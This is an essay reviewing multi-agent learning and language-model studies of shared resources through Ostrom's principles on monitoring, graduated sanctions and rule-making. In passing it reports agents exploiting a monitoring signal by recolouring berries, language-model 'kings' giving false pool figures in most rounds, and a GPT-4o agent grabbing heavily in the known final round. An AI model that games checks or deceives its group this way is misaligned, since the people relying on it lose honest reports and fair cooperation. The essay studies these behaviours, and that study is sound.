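- If it hits someone when the classifier puts the chance of disapproval at 50% or more, it gains α.
- If it hits someone when the estimate is below 50%, it loses β.
- If it doesn't hit anyone, it neither gains nor loses.

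In one game, sixteen agents share a field with 384 places where red, green or blue berries can grow. Each colour ripens faster the more of the field it occupies, so a field of one colour produces three times as many berries as one split equally between all three. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and the other half get twice as much from green. Replanting takes time that an agent could spend eating. The group therefore has to agree on a colour and get enough agents to plant it.

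In this game, α was 0.2 and β was 0.4. In a second game, where agents had to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up, α was 1 and β was 2. An apple was also worth 1, so punishing in line with the group could bring as much reward as eating one.

Agents without the classifier and its rewards struggled to cooperate in either game. Agents with them more often settled on one colour or one kind of pollution, and they earned more even after the losses from punishment. They hit one another about as often in the berry game and more often in the pollution game, but they were more likely to target agents that ate without planting or planted the wrong colour.

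The norm came from accidents early in training. If a few agents happened to plant blue and hit those that did not, the classifiers learned this pattern and the extra rewards reinforced it. This is better evidence of a learned norm than anything in the berry-taboo experiments, because the program did not specify what to forbid. Some groups ended up with blue fields although every agent preferred either red or green, so the ability to enforce a norm doesn't guarantee a good one.

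Agents could still recognise a free rider with little effort, because an agent that planted red turned red and one that ate without planting usually turned grey. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this to a child with chocolate on its face, whom an adult can scold without having seen the theft.

In an early version of the berry game, the agents learned to exploit the signal. Once the field was nearly all one colour, honest planters had little left to replant and turned grey when they ate, so they learned to recolour berries rapidly just to avoid looking like free riders. The designers responded by making agents less likely to turn grey as the field became more uniform.

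Vinitsky and colleagues also tested agents that learned only from punishments they had seen themselves. These agents did better than ordinary learners, but not as well as agents with the full public record. The classifiers also had to stop learning partway through training, because otherwise the group's reward rose sharply and then fell. The researchers were unsure why, but suggested that once an offence has become rare, the classifier may forget that the group used to punish it.

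The designer rewards agents for joining in punishment, so the agents learned whom to punish but did not have to discover a reason to do it. The reward resembles the satisfaction people may get from punishing someone the whole village condemns, and Vinitsky and colleagues think humans do have such a motive.

### Inspectors who copy the rich

Gupta and colleagues made inspection a separate decision in their simulated fishery. They first tested it with simple rule-based agents, then replaced these with language models.

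In each round, an agent picks one of the others at random and inspects it with probability *m*. If the other agent's catch exceeds the group's limit, the inspector punishes it with probability *p*. The limit is the median of the agents' proposals. An agent that starts the round with wealth *P* ends it with

*P* + *h* − *c* − γ*B* − β*V*,

where *h* is its catch and *c* is what it must eat. *B* is 1 if the agent punished somebody and 0 otherwise, and *V* is 1 if somebody punished it. The punisher therefore pays γ and the offender pays a fixed penalty β. An agent whose wealth falls below zero starves.

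Suppose each of ten agents inspects half the time and punishes half the violations it finds. Each of the nine others then punishes a given offender with probability 0.25/9, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − 0.25/9)⁹, or about 22%. With β at 10, one of the values Gupta and colleagues used, an agent that breaks the limit loses 2.2 fish per round on average, so taking two fish too many would leave it slightly worse off.

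The agents also copy each other. An agent with wealth *P* meets another with wealth *P*′ and adopts its fishing effort, inspection rate and preferred limit with probability

1/(1 + e^(−δ(*P*′ − *P*))),

where δ sets how strongly wealth matters. If the two are equally rich, the chance is one half, and it approaches 1 if the other agent is much richer.

The payoff equation subtracts nothing for inspecting, and the only value that the appendix to Gupta and colleagues lists for γ is 0. With these values, an agent that watches its neighbours is no poorer than an otherwise identical one that never does. This makes the model a poor test of second-order free riding. If inspectors were worse off, agents would copy richer neighbours who inspect less, and inspection would die out. Here an inspection rate can still spread, but mainly because the agent that has it is rich for some other reason. Agents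 do not copy the probability of punishing at all.

In the validation runs, cooperation collapsed faster and the fish ran out sooner when the experimenters switched off punishment after round 15. In a wider set of trials, with 100 runs for each combination of penalty and growth rate, heavier penalties generally helped groups last longer when the fish grew at a moderate rate. The last question in this reference's test is whether the harvest suffers without the behaviour. It did in these runs, but the punishing was built in.

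Gupta and colleagues also compared altruistic with selfish agents. All-altruist groups lasted longest in the poor lake, and mixed groups lasted longest in the rich one. According to the appendix, selfish agents punish less, as second-order free riders would. But its parameter table lists punishing probabilities of up to 0.1 for altruists and between 0.4 and 0.5 for selfish agents. Unless the table has the two rows switched, the selfish agents were more likely to punish, and the comparison can't show what happens when selfish agents leave punishing to others.

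With language models, agents no longer decide whether to inspect one another. Under the prompt, each agent observes every villager's fishing effort and total payoff, then chooses one villager to punish or nobody. The prompt has a place for the punisher's cost, so a model could at least weigh that cost.

Gupta and colleagues tested seven models. In the poor lake, groups based on the larger models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o) lasted longer if they started with altruistic beliefs, while groups based on smaller models collapsed early regardless of their starting beliefs. In the rich lake, the DeepSeek-R1 groups had a statistically significant lead. The smaller models often did better there with selfish beliefs, because altruistic groups sometimes caught too little and starved.

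The article doesn't show that these differences come from policing. It reports how long groups lasted and which norms they proposed, but not how often each model punished or whether it punished real offenders. The experimenters removed voting and learning from peers in some runs, but did not run the language models without punishment. The example norms hint at a difference in policing, though they don't show whether agents enforced what they proposed. By round 40, a DeepSeek-R1 group was proposing to monitor the resource closely, and by round 50 it was proposing penalties for effort outside a narrow range. The GPT-4o examples mention neither.

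Seeing what the neighbours earn can also make things worse, because agents may learn not only who is cheating but also that cheating is profitable. Groups that could learn from successful peers but had no shared norm lasted 17.6 rounds on average, compared with 21.0 across all of these trials. Gupta and colleagues suggest that agents copied whoever had caught the most in the short run.

### Who watches the monitors?

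Every agent in these designs can punish, so the monitors are always users. But the field studies favoured monitors who are also accountable to the other users if they harass the innocent or ignore violations.

| Design | An agent that punishes without cause | An agent that never punishes |
|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | Loses 1, as for any hit, and risks retaliation | Stays behind richer neighbours, if it minds that |
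| Köster and colleagues | Loses 20 and collects no bounty | Misses the bounties |
| Vinitsky and colleagues | Loses β, if its own classifier disagrees | Misses α |
| Gupta and colleagues, rule-based agents | Cannot occur | Loses nothing |
| Gupta and colleagues, language models | Pays the same as for a justified penalty | Saves the cost of punishing, if there is one |

When an agent is penalised at all for monitoring badly, the penalty mostly comes from the program rather than from other agents. The agents in Vinitsky and colleagues' study come closest to the human case, since their classifiers reflect what the rest of the group does. But the agents' colours show only who has planted and who has eaten, and don't change when an agent fires at a neighbour that has done nothing wrong.

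Retaliation is a poor substitute because it deters good monitors as well as bad ones. In a theoretical argument for their results, Hughes and colleagues suggest that agents that police others avoid hitting each other for fear of being hit back. If so, monitors are less likely to correct each other than to correct other agents. Participants in Janssen and colleagues' laboratory grid also gave fear of retaliation as a reason for not punishing.

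By the definitions used here, designers built in the means of detecting offences and most of the motive to punish them. Agents have learned to police each other once a designer made it worthwhile, and the agents in Vinitsky and colleagues' study also learned which behaviour to punish. No selfish agent in these studies learned to accept a real loss of reward to enforce rules for the common good. None of the designs allows agents to hold monitors accountable by hiring, supervising and dismissing them.

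The language-model fishery almost makes a metanorm possible, since its villagers can propose any policy they can put into words. They could vote to require everyone who sees overfishing to punish it. The prompts show each villager's effort and wealth but not whom it punished, however, so the others would have no direct way to tell who had seen overfishing and left it unpunished.

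## Do penalties become graduated?

The communities Ostrom studied usually started with a small penalty and increased it for serious or repeated offences. Learning agents have had little chance to do the same, because designers normally fix the size of the penalty. A hit reduces its target's reward by 50 in Hughes and colleagues' orchard and by 35 in Köster and colleagues' berry game, regardless of what the target has done or how often.

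### Why start small?

Monitors sometimes accuse the wrong person, and a light first penalty limits the harm. Suppose 100 honest irrigators share a canal, and the guard wrongly reports each of them in 2% of seasons. If the association expels people at the first report, it loses about a third of them within 20 seasons (1 − 0.98²⁰ is about 0.33). If it fines people a few pennies for each of the first two reports and expels them at the third, it loses fewer than one in a hundred. The drawback is that real thieves stay longer. A thief who has a 50% chance of being reported each season is expelled after six seasons on average instead of two.

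The same arithmetic applies to people who break a rule by accident. Pitt and colleagues' simulated institution expelled many members for a single offence, sometimes an honest mistake, until the programmers added graduated penalties.

People also break rules for reasons the rule-makers did not foresee. A farmer may take water out of turn because his crop is dying, and a small fine lets him save it and remain a member. The thirty intruders in one of McKean's Japanese villages also had reasons for breaking the rules, and if the village had banished them for taking some poles, it would have lost several leading households.

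People may come to treat a small fine as a price. The fine deters a selfish user only if he believes the group will impose a heavier penalty next time.

Theorists disagree about whether graduation is worth this risk. Iwasa and Lee (2013), in *Graduated punishment is efficient in resource management if people are heterogeneous*, found that fines that grow with the size of the offence can maximise the group's total payoff. Zosh, Pape and colleagues (2024), in *Evolving Sustainable Institutions in Agent-Based Simulations with Learning*, summarise the model as showing that graduation works best when people differ in how strongly they respond to differences in payoff, and when false reports are rare. A group that can't trust its guard gains little by matching each fine closely to the amount he says somebody took. This second condition need not contradict the canal example, where the penalty depends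 on the number of reports rather than the size of the offence.

Strict punishment did better than graduated punishment in Shimao and Nakamaru's model of individuals interacting in a network (*Strict or Graduated Punishment?*, 2013). Couto, Pacheco and Santos conclude from this result and Iwasa and Lee's that the answer may depend on the dilemma people face (*Governance of risky public goods under graduated punishment*, 2020). They also point out that in Iwasa and Lee's model the punisher loses nothing by punishing.

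Experiments with people give some support to graduated penalties. Van Klingeren and Buskens (2024) compared strict penalties with graduated ones, which depend on the offender's history, in *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources*. Zosh and colleagues report that the graduated penalties worked better in the long term, though only under specific conditions.

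Some real commons have managed without graduated sanctions. Shin and colleagues, cited by Zosh and colleagues, found that South Korean fishing groups that caught mobile species needed graduated sanctions to manage them successfully, while groups that harvested stationary species did not. De Moor and her co-authors found some evidence from historical European commons that graduated sanctions are not always necessary where a community has other institutions. Agents that never develop graduated penalties may therefore be missing something useful, but only if their world contains errors, differences between users or some other reason for leniency.

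### Fines that rise with the number of offenders

Couto and colleagues built graduation into a model of climate agreements. Individuals from a population of 100 meet in groups of four, each with an endowment of 1. Cooperators give 0.1 towards preventing a disaster, and defectors give nothing. If fewer than three of the four contribute, there is a probability *r* that everyone in the group loses whatever they have left. Punishers also give 0.1 and pay a tax of 0.03 to support an institution that fines each defector 0.3. One punisher is enough to support it. Individuals tend to copy others who are doing better, and occasionally switch strategies at random.

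In the graduated version, the fine is proportional to

1/(1 + e^(−*g*(*d* − 1))),

where *d* is the number of defectors in the group and *g* sets how steeply the fine rises. With *g* at 2.5, this factor is 0.50 for one defector, 0.92 for two and 0.99 for three. To make the comparison fair, Couto and colleagues scaled the fines so that their average over all values of *d* matched the strict fine.

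Graduated fines alone produced more cooperators but hardly any more punishers, so second-order free riding remained. When the tax on punishers also rose and fell with the number of defectors, more individuals became punishers, because they paid very little in groups with hardly anyone to punish. At low values of *r*, groups with graduated fines and taxes prevented the disaster more than three times as often as groups with strict ones. Much of the benefit therefore comes from keeping the tax low when there are few defectors, which is separate from any benefit of leniency toward offenders.

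This also differs from Ostrom's kind of graduation because a defector's fine depends on what the others do. A first-time defector who defects alongside two others pays nearly twice as much as a habitual defector in a group that otherwise contributes. The formula would have charged a group of thirty intruders the highest rate, but the Japanese village let them off with a donation to the school.

### Twenty-five steps for everyone

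In Perolat and colleagues' apple-harvesting game, every hit from the beam removes its target for 25 steps, whatever the target has done.

The loss in apples does vary, but in the wrong direction. An agent that would have picked an apple every five steps loses five apples by sitting out 25 steps. In an almost bare orchard, it loses almost none. So the penalty is lightest when apples are scarcest, which is when careless picking is most likely to destroy a patch for the rest of the episode.

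It isn't clear that a hit is a penalty. A penalty responds to something the target did, but these agents learned to fire because hitting a competitor keeps it from taking apples, even if it has picked carefully all episode. The beam also removes any agent in its path, so a bystander can be removed for the same 25 steps as the intended target.

Perolat and colleagues measured how many steps agents spent out of the game, but not what those agents had been doing just before they were hit. To show that hits work as sanctions, one would have to compare the recent harvests of the agents that were hit with those of other agents the shooter could have hit. If heavy harvesters were more likely to be hit, the hits could reasonably be called punishment, though still not graduated punishment. Otherwise, agents would be using the beam to compete for apples.

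### A game where fines can take any shape

Zosh and colleagues set out to see whether graduated sanctions would emerge when nobody had decided their shape in advance. In their game, four agents each choose a harvest *h* from 0 to 5 in every round. An agent's payoff is

*h* − 0.8*m* − 0.05*m*²,

where *m* is the average harvest of all four. An agent keeps the whole benefit of what it takes, while the damage depends on the average and falls on everyone. (The resource starts afresh each round, so overuse makes the agents poorer but never ruins the resource.)

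If all four agents take the same amount, *m* equals *h* and each receives 0.2*h* − 0.05*h*². Each agent gets the most, 0.20, when all of them take 2. If all of them take 5, each gets −0.25.

A selfish agent faces a different calculation. Taking one more unit raises the average by only a quarter, so its payoff rises at a rate of

1 − 0.8/4 − 0.1*m*/4 = 0.8 − 0.025*m*.

This stays positive until the average reaches 32. No agent can take more than 5, so every selfish agent takes 5.

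To prevent this, a fine must be at least as large as what an agent gains by taking more. If the other three agents take 2 each, an agent that also takes 2 gets 0.20. If it takes 3, the average rises to 2.25 and the agent gets 3 − 1.8 − 0.253, or about 0.947, so a fine of 0.747 removes the advantage. The same calculation gives fines of 1.488 for taking 4 and 2.222 for taking 5.

These fines are the best for perfectly rational agents that make rare random mistakes, because lower fines don't deter and higher ones make the agents poorer whenever someone makes a mistake. The schedule isn't graduated, because each step up is slightly smaller than the one before (0.747, 0.741 and 0.734). If the group gets the money from fines back, any fines at or above these levels do equally well, including the maximum for every offence.

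### What a planner does with learners

Zosh and colleagues then replaced the rational agents with learners. Each learner tracks the average payoff from each harvest level. At first it explores in every round, choosing levels with higher averages more often. The share of rounds in which it explores falls to about 61% after 1,000 rounds and 8% after 5,000. In the other rounds, it chooses the level with the highest average. Without fines, selfish learners soon settled on a harvest of 5.

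In most versions, the learners also generalise. After taking 3 and seeing the result, an agent adjusts its estimate for 3 and, to a lesser degree, its estimates for nearby harvests such as 2 and 4.

A separate program, the planner, looks for the fine schedule that gives the agents the highest total payoff. It starts with random fines between 0 and 10 and makes seven altered copies of the schedule. It then simulates five times how the agents would learn under each, and keeps the best. It repeats this for 10,000 rounds, and the whole search runs from 25 starting points.

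The last column of the table shows how much of the gap between −0.25 and 0.20 each schedule closed, counting fines as losses unless the agents got the money back.

| Who set the fines | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Welfare recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory for rational agents | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.49 | 2.22 | 15.2% |
| Planner; agents don't generalise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.92 | 2.13 | 2.42 | 91.3% |
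| Planner; agents generalise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 | 1.70 | 10 | 91.5% |
| Planner; agents generalise and get the fines back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 10 | 9.99 | Not reported |
| Voters; agents generalise | 0.05 | 2.70 | 0.01 | 2.92 | 1.75 | 5.53 | 81.1% |

The theoretical schedule did very badly with learners. For agents that generalise, the planner set the fines for taking 3 and 4 about a quarter higher on average than in the theoretical schedule, and the fine for taking 5 about four and a half times as high. Zosh and colleagues explain that rational agents make mistakes at random, whereas learners explore most where they expect the best payoffs. Higher fines discourage learners from trying the most harmful harvests.

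The size of the payoff advantage from taking 2 rather than 3 probably matters as well. Under the theoretical fines, taking 2 is no better than taking 3 when the others take 2, and only about 0.06 better when they all take 5. An agent's payoff drops by about 0.25 whenever one neighbour takes one more unit, so a learner can hardly detect the advantage of taking 2 while the others are still experimenting. That advantage is at least 0.17 with a fine of 0.92 and at least 0.24 with a fine of 0.99.

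### Is the schedule graduated?

Zosh and colleagues describe the planner's schedule for generalising agents (0.99, 1.70 and 10) as graduated. Their definition requires the fine to rise with the harvest and each increase to be larger than the last. The increases are 0.99, 0.71 and 8.30, so the second is too small. They acknowledge this and say the schedule "nearly satisfies" the definition.

They would also expect the first fine to be small compared with the minimum that would deter a rational agent. The first fine is 0.99, which is a third larger than that minimum and also larger than the first fine for agents that don't generalise. The smallest first fine that any planner found was 0.80, in the schedule that Zosh and colleagues call almost draconian.

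The evidence for the shape is also thin. The published schedule is the best result from 25 searches, and Zosh and colleagues don't say whether the other 24 looked similar. They also didn't try each schedule on the other kind of agent. The two schedules recovered almost the same share of welfare, so the steep final fine may make little difference once agents have learned to avoid a harvest of 5.

The version where agents get the fines back gives better evidence for a related effect. The planner can then punish heavily without making the group poorer. When the agents did not generalise, the planner set the fine for taking 3 near the maximum of 10. When they generalised, the fine for taking 3 was only 0.80, while the fines for 4 and 5 stayed at or near the maximum. Zosh and colleagues explain that a huge fine for taking 3 also makes a generalising agent less likely to take 2, the planner's target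 harvest.

If the penalty for a small excess is harsh, users who aren't sure exactly where the limit is may stay well below it, and the group then loses harvests it could safely have had. The theory of rational users leaves out this reason for leniency.

The model fits Ostrom's cases less well in other ways. It implies that fines should be harshest where the money stays in the community, but in the Japanese villages the penalties for ordinary offences were light, even though the detectives kept the cash and saké and the school received the donation. Those villagers could resent a penalty or stop helping with the common work, which the simulated agents cannot do. The model also assumes that the planner observes every harvest correctly and at no cost.

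A bigger difference is the size of the first fine. Guards at Castellón charged only a few pennies, which could work as a reminder because, on Ostrom's account, most farmers wanted to follow the rule as long as others did. The learning agents in this game respond only to payoffs, so a token fine is of no use to a planner. If the fine for taking 3 were below 0.747, an agent would get a higher payoff by taking 3 and paying the fine.

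A small first fine could still deter selfish agents if a much larger one followed the second offence. But in this game the fine depends only on the current round's harvest, so an agent that takes 5 for the hundredth time pays the same fine as the first time. Zosh and colleagues leave repeat offences to future work, so they have tested only the half of Ostrom's fifth principle that concerns the seriousness of an offence.

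Even for that half, the harvesting agents did not learn to graduate penalties. The power to fine was built in, a separate program found the schedule of fines, and the agents learned how much to harvest under it.

### Fines chosen by vote

In a further version, the agents vote on the fines. Two parties each begin with a random schedule of fines. Every agent runs a few simulations of its own future under both schedules and votes for the party whose schedule leaves it better off. The winning party keeps its schedule for the next election. The losing party tries a variation on its schedule, and keeps the variation if it attracts at least as many votes as before. This process runs for 20,000 elections. The parties' only aim is to win. They always enact the schedule they promised, and gain nothing from the fines.

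The schedule of fines that emerged made 2 the most profitable harvest, and the agents learned to take it. Oddly, the fine for taking 4 was lower than the fine for taking 3, and an agent that took only 1 had to pay 2.70. The fine for taking 1 served no purpose, because even without it, an agent that takes 1 while the others take 2 gets −0.55 instead of 0.20.

Zosh and colleagues had expected democracy to find much the same schedule as the planner. They attribute the difference to competition between the parties. A party that keeps winning has no reason to improve its schedule. Its opponent improves only until no similar schedule is better, and if it still loses, neither party changes its schedule again. Doubling the number of elections made no noticeable difference.

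Zosh and colleagues compare this to an auction in which the highest bidder pays only the second-highest bid. The voters get a schedule just good enough to beat the alternative. They still recovered 81% of the lost welfare, although each voter considered only its own interests and could choose between only two schedules. The parties could set all six fines as they liked, so they could have graduated them at any point, but they did not learn to.

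### A harvest cap is not a light penalty

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) applies Ostrom's fifth principle in a study of language-model agents. Borah adapted a laboratory experiment that Ostrom designed with James Cox and James Walker, in which one person has more power over a shared pool than the other three.

Four agents, all based on the same model, share a pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. In each round they take money in multiples of $3, and what remains doubles, up to a maximum of $120. If less than $12 remains, the pool collapses. A full pool can therefore lose $60 per round, or $15 per agent, and recover completely. An agent's payoff is a third of what it took plus a quarter of what the group left behind. Taking another $3 adds 1 to an agent's payoff and subtracts 0.75 because less remains, so the agent gains 0.25 while the group's total payoff falls by 2.

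Borah compared four conditions. In the first, four equals choose at the same time, and each can take up to $30. In the second, one agent is a boss who moves last and sees what the three workers took, but has the same $30 limit. In the third, a king also moves last and can take everything that remains. In the fourth, the king first announces how much is in the pool, truthfully or not, and the others see only the announcement.

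The table gives the average number of rounds that the pool lasted for six of the eleven models, with five runs for each entry.

| Model | Equals | Boss | King | Announcing king |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| o3 | 12.0 | 8.4 | 7.2 | 8.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 12.0 | 7.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| o4-mini | 8.8 | 4.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.0 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

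Across all eleven models, the share of runs that reached the last round was 34.5% lower with a boss than with equals, 72.7% lower with a king and 87.3% lower with a king who made announcements. In the six models above, the kings who made announcements gave a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds. The results hardly changed when Borah replaced the words "king" and "peasant" with neutral labels for two of the models, so the models were probably not just reproducing a familiar story about kings.

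Most of the models could work out how to preserve the pool. GPT-4o-mini answered all 50 questions about sustainable harvests correctly in a separate test, but the pool still collapsed in the first or second round under a GPT-4o-mini king.

Borah calls the boss's $30 limit "analogous to a graduated sanction" and attributes the difference in results between boss and king to it. The limit helped. The pool lasted an average of 8.23 rounds with a boss and 4.53 with a king, and in 30 paired runs it lasted longer under the boss 22 times and under the king once.

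But a cap removes an action altogether, whereas a sanction leaves it open and makes it less attractive. In Ostrom's framework, a cap is a choice rule, which determines what an actor may do, while a fine is a payoff rule. Since the boss cannot take $33, nobody has to catch it doing so, and there is no first offence to punish lightly or second one to punish more severely. Expressed as a fine schedule, the cap would be a fine of zero up to $30 and an infinite fine above that, with no gradation between them.

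The cap is also too high to mark where overuse begins. At $30, it is twice an equal share of the sustainable harvest, and four agents that each took the maximum would empty a full pool in one round. GPT-5's boss took about $30 in every round without penalty, and the pool survived because the three workers took only about $9 each. Under graduated sanctions, the boss would have paid a little for the first of those rounds and much more by the twelfth.

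Borah's experiment shows that limiting the most powerful member can save a commons. This cap is built into the simulation, and it relates more to Ostrom's second principle, on limits to what people take, than to her fifth, on graduated sanctions. These sanctions cannot arise in the game because the agents cannot penalise one another. Borah lists sanctioning among the things the simulation leaves out.

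The runs with GPT-4o also show that any test of graduated penalties will have to deal with agents that know when the game ends. The GPT-4o king typically took about $15 a round until the eleventh round, then about $75 in the twelfth. The model's written reasoning was that this was the final month and regeneration no longer needed to be considered. A penalty that rises with repetition would have done little to stop it, because an agent that knows which round is last can save its first offence for that round and pay the lightest fine. Irrigators who expect to farm beside the same neighbours for life have no known last round in which to do this.

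## Can learning agents make their own rules?

The agents in Borah's game had no say in the boss's $30 limit. Under Ostrom's third principle, collective choice, they could have helped change it. Agents in a standard harvesting game can't change the rules, however well they learn.

### Why the rules stay fixed

The rules of a Markov game are its transition rule and its rewards. The experimenter writes both before play begins, and they stay the same throughout. The agents only choose actions.

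The rules of the game include both what a village would call nature and what it would call law. In Perolat and colleagues' orchard, the speed at which apples grow back is nature. The 25 steps that an agent spends out of the game after being hit are more like a penalty, which a village could have set at 10 or 50. The agents can't change either one. They can get into the habit of staying in their own corners, but the game gives them no way to make a collective choice about the rules, such as deciding that from tomorrow a hit will remove its target for 50 steps.

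Actions do change the state, so the experimenter can make a rule changeable by moving it there. This takes three additions:

1. The state records the rule in force, ρ, alongside the amount of grass or fish.
2. Agents have actions for proposing a new rule and for approving or rejecting it. If enough of them approve, the transition rule replaces ρ with the proposal.
3. The transition rule or the rewards depend on ρ, so that breaking the rule is impossible or has consequences.

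Suppose each of four agents on the invented pasture may eat at most ρ units per round, and an agent that tries to eat more gets only ρ. Without this rule, an agent that cuts its meal from 5 units to 2.5 leaves grass for the other three to take. By voting for a limit of 2.5, it can get them to hold back too. With a discount factor of 0.9, shared restraint gives each agent a higher discounted return than rapid depletion, so four selfish agents would all gain from approving the limit. At 0.5, depletion gives the higher return, and all four would do better to reject the limit.

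A reinforcement learner may still struggle to discover this. If five learners vote at random, any one vote decides the result only three times in eight, and the benefit of a good limit comes many rounds later.

The procedure for changing ρ is also part of the transition rule. An experimenter could move this procedure into the state too, and let agents vote on whether changing ρ requires a majority or unanimity. But the experimenter would then have to write a further rule for how that vote works.

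Researchers have given agents various amounts of freedom over their rules.

| What the agents can do | What the experimenter fixes | What enforces the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Join one of two groups | Both groups' rules | Other members, if they choose to |
| Sign a contract | Which contracts are possible | The program |
| Write rules in words and vote on them | The voting procedure and the game itself | Nothing |
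| Write laws as code and vote on them | The voting procedure and what a law may change | The program |

### Choosing between two sets of rules

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let language-model agents choose every round between a group that allows sanctions and one that does not. They adapted the game from an experiment that Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach ran with people in 2006.

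Seven agents play 15 rounds. After choosing a group, each agent receives 20 tokens and decides how many to contribute to the group's project. The program multiplies the contributions by 1.6 and divides the result equally among the group's members. If all seven are in the same group, a contributed token returns only about 0.23 to its contributor, so a selfish agent contributes nothing. Members of the group with sanctions can then spend further tokens to reward or punish each other. Each token spent on a reward gives the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on a punishment takes 3 from the agent being punished. The agents can't talk, and the experimenters shuffle their names every round, so no agent can build a reputation.

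| Players | Chose the group with sanctions | Average contribution, out of 20 | Free riders | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 92.9% by the end | 18.3 | Close to 0% by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.6% | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.5% | 14.3 | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 97.5% | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.9% | 14.9 | 0% | 0.50 |
| o1-mini | 28.0% | 5.4 | 69.3% | 0.60 |
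| o1-preview | 47.6% | 9.2 | 51.4% | 0.08 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 42.9% | 9.3 | 7.2% | 0.22 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 100.0% | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 70.5% | 12.6 | 29.5% | 0.88 |

Free riders here are agents that contributed 5 tokens or fewer. The last five rows are reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. They often free-rode, and o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning doesn't necessarily lead to cooperation. At medium effort, however, o3-mini always chose the group with sanctions and never free-rode. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort come from single runs, and all these models date from early 2025 or before.

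The models that cooperated enforced cooperation differently from people. People punished more often than they rewarded, while every model did the reverse. GPT-4o joined the group with sanctions almost every time and hardly ever punished anyone there. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues therefore doubt whether the models understand deterrence.

The agents in this game can choose between groups but can't change the rules of either, like a fisher who moves to a harbour whose rules he prefers. The voters in Zosh and colleagues' model had slightly more influence because they elected the party whose fines suited them, but the parties set the fines.

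### Signing a contract

Selfish agents that can make binding agreements can solve many problems they otherwise couldn't. In the invented example of the river, the agent that cleaned ended up 10 apples worse off, while each of the other four gained 10. Suppose those four can sign a contract to give the cleaner 4 apples each. The cleaner then gains 6 apples overall (16 − 10), and so does each of the others (10 − 4). If the contract takes effect only when everyone signs, a selfish agent has good reason to sign it.

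Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) added formal contracts to Markov games in *Get It in Writing*. They proved that if agents can observe the whole state and the range of possible contracts is rich enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the game with contracts is socially optimal. In such an equilibrium, no agent could gain by changing its strategy alone at any point in the game. Roughly speaking, if agents were heading for a worse outcome, one of them could propose a contract that led to a better one and shared the gain.

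The theorem identifies behavior that agents would have no reason to depart from, but they may not learn that behavior. Christoffersen and colleagues discuss practical problems with learning in the enlarged game and propose a training method that they report leads to high welfare.

The program also enforces these contracts perfectly. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner wanted to know how people could keep their promises without an outside enforcer, and this approach avoids that problem by assuming one. An agent can also refuse to sign a contract, whereas a cattle owner in Törbel who loses the vote on a village statute at the annual meeting still has to follow it.

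### Rules that nothing enforces

Language-model agents can also agree on rules in conversation. In GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, agents fish from a shared lake for up to 12 months. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that the agents alternate between choosing their catches simultaneously and discussing whatever they like, and that the game ends early if the fish run out. They can agree on a quota, but each agent still decides how much to take. Borah reports that only a small fraction of the models in the original study sustained the resource, mostly because the others could not reason about the long-term consequences of their harvests.

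Several later versions add formal procedures without making the results binding. Gupta and colleagues' language-model villagers vote on a norm but can ignore it. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026), elected leaders promote an agenda, but each agent chooses its catch privately.

Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, studied how much the wording of such rules matters. They define a constitution as a list of rules in ordinary language, each with a priority, which the agents read in their prompts. Their formal definition separates the constitution from the dynamics of the environment, so a new constitution changes what agents read but not what they are able to do. (This isn't a constitution in Ostrom's sense, because most of its rules concern daily conduct.)

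Six agents in two teams gather wood, stone and gems for building projects. Every ten turns, the program eliminates the agent that has contributed least. Kumar and colleagues score each society as

*S* = max(0, 0.5*P* + 0.3*V* − 0.2*C*),

where *P* is progress on the projects, *V* is the share of agents that survive and *C* measures attacks and thefts. Only two of the six can survive, so the score can't exceed 0.6.

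A language model outside the society rewrites the constitution after reading what happened under it, and a search program keeps the versions that score best. After 30 iterations, the best constitution had an average score of 0.556, compared with 0.332 for one that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote in a single attempt and 0.249 for instructions to be helpful, harmless and honest. The evolved rules were specific. For example, agents were instructed to deposit resources immediately.

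The search program found good rules, but as with Zosh and colleagues' planner, the agents that lived under the rules had no part in choosing them. *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) therefore compared evolved constitutions with ones that agents wrote for themselves.

In the self-governing groups, six agents started with no rules. Every ten turns, each could propose up to two amendments, which were decided by simple majority without debate. Niranjani and colleagues compared these groups with groups that had an evolved constitution and groups that had none, in three settings, ten times each. In a version of the building game, groups with evolved rules averaged 0.458, groups that voted on their rules 0.319 and groups with no rules 0.257, though the difference between the last two could easily be due to chance. In a trading game, the three kinds of group did about equally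 well.

The most informative setting was a public goods game. Each round, agents divide 10 tokens between themselves and a pool, and the program multiplies the pool by *m* and shares it equally. The search had evolved its rules with *m* at 1.5, when everyone is better off if all contribute. Niranjani and colleagues then tried the same rules at lower values. (The scores are best compared within a row, because the benchmark for wealth depends on *m*.)

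| Value of *m* | No rules | Rules by vote | Evolved rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.332 | 0.380 | 0.470 |
| 1.0 | 0.422 | 0.465 | 0.475 |
| 0.75 | 0.513 | 0.536 | 0.477 |

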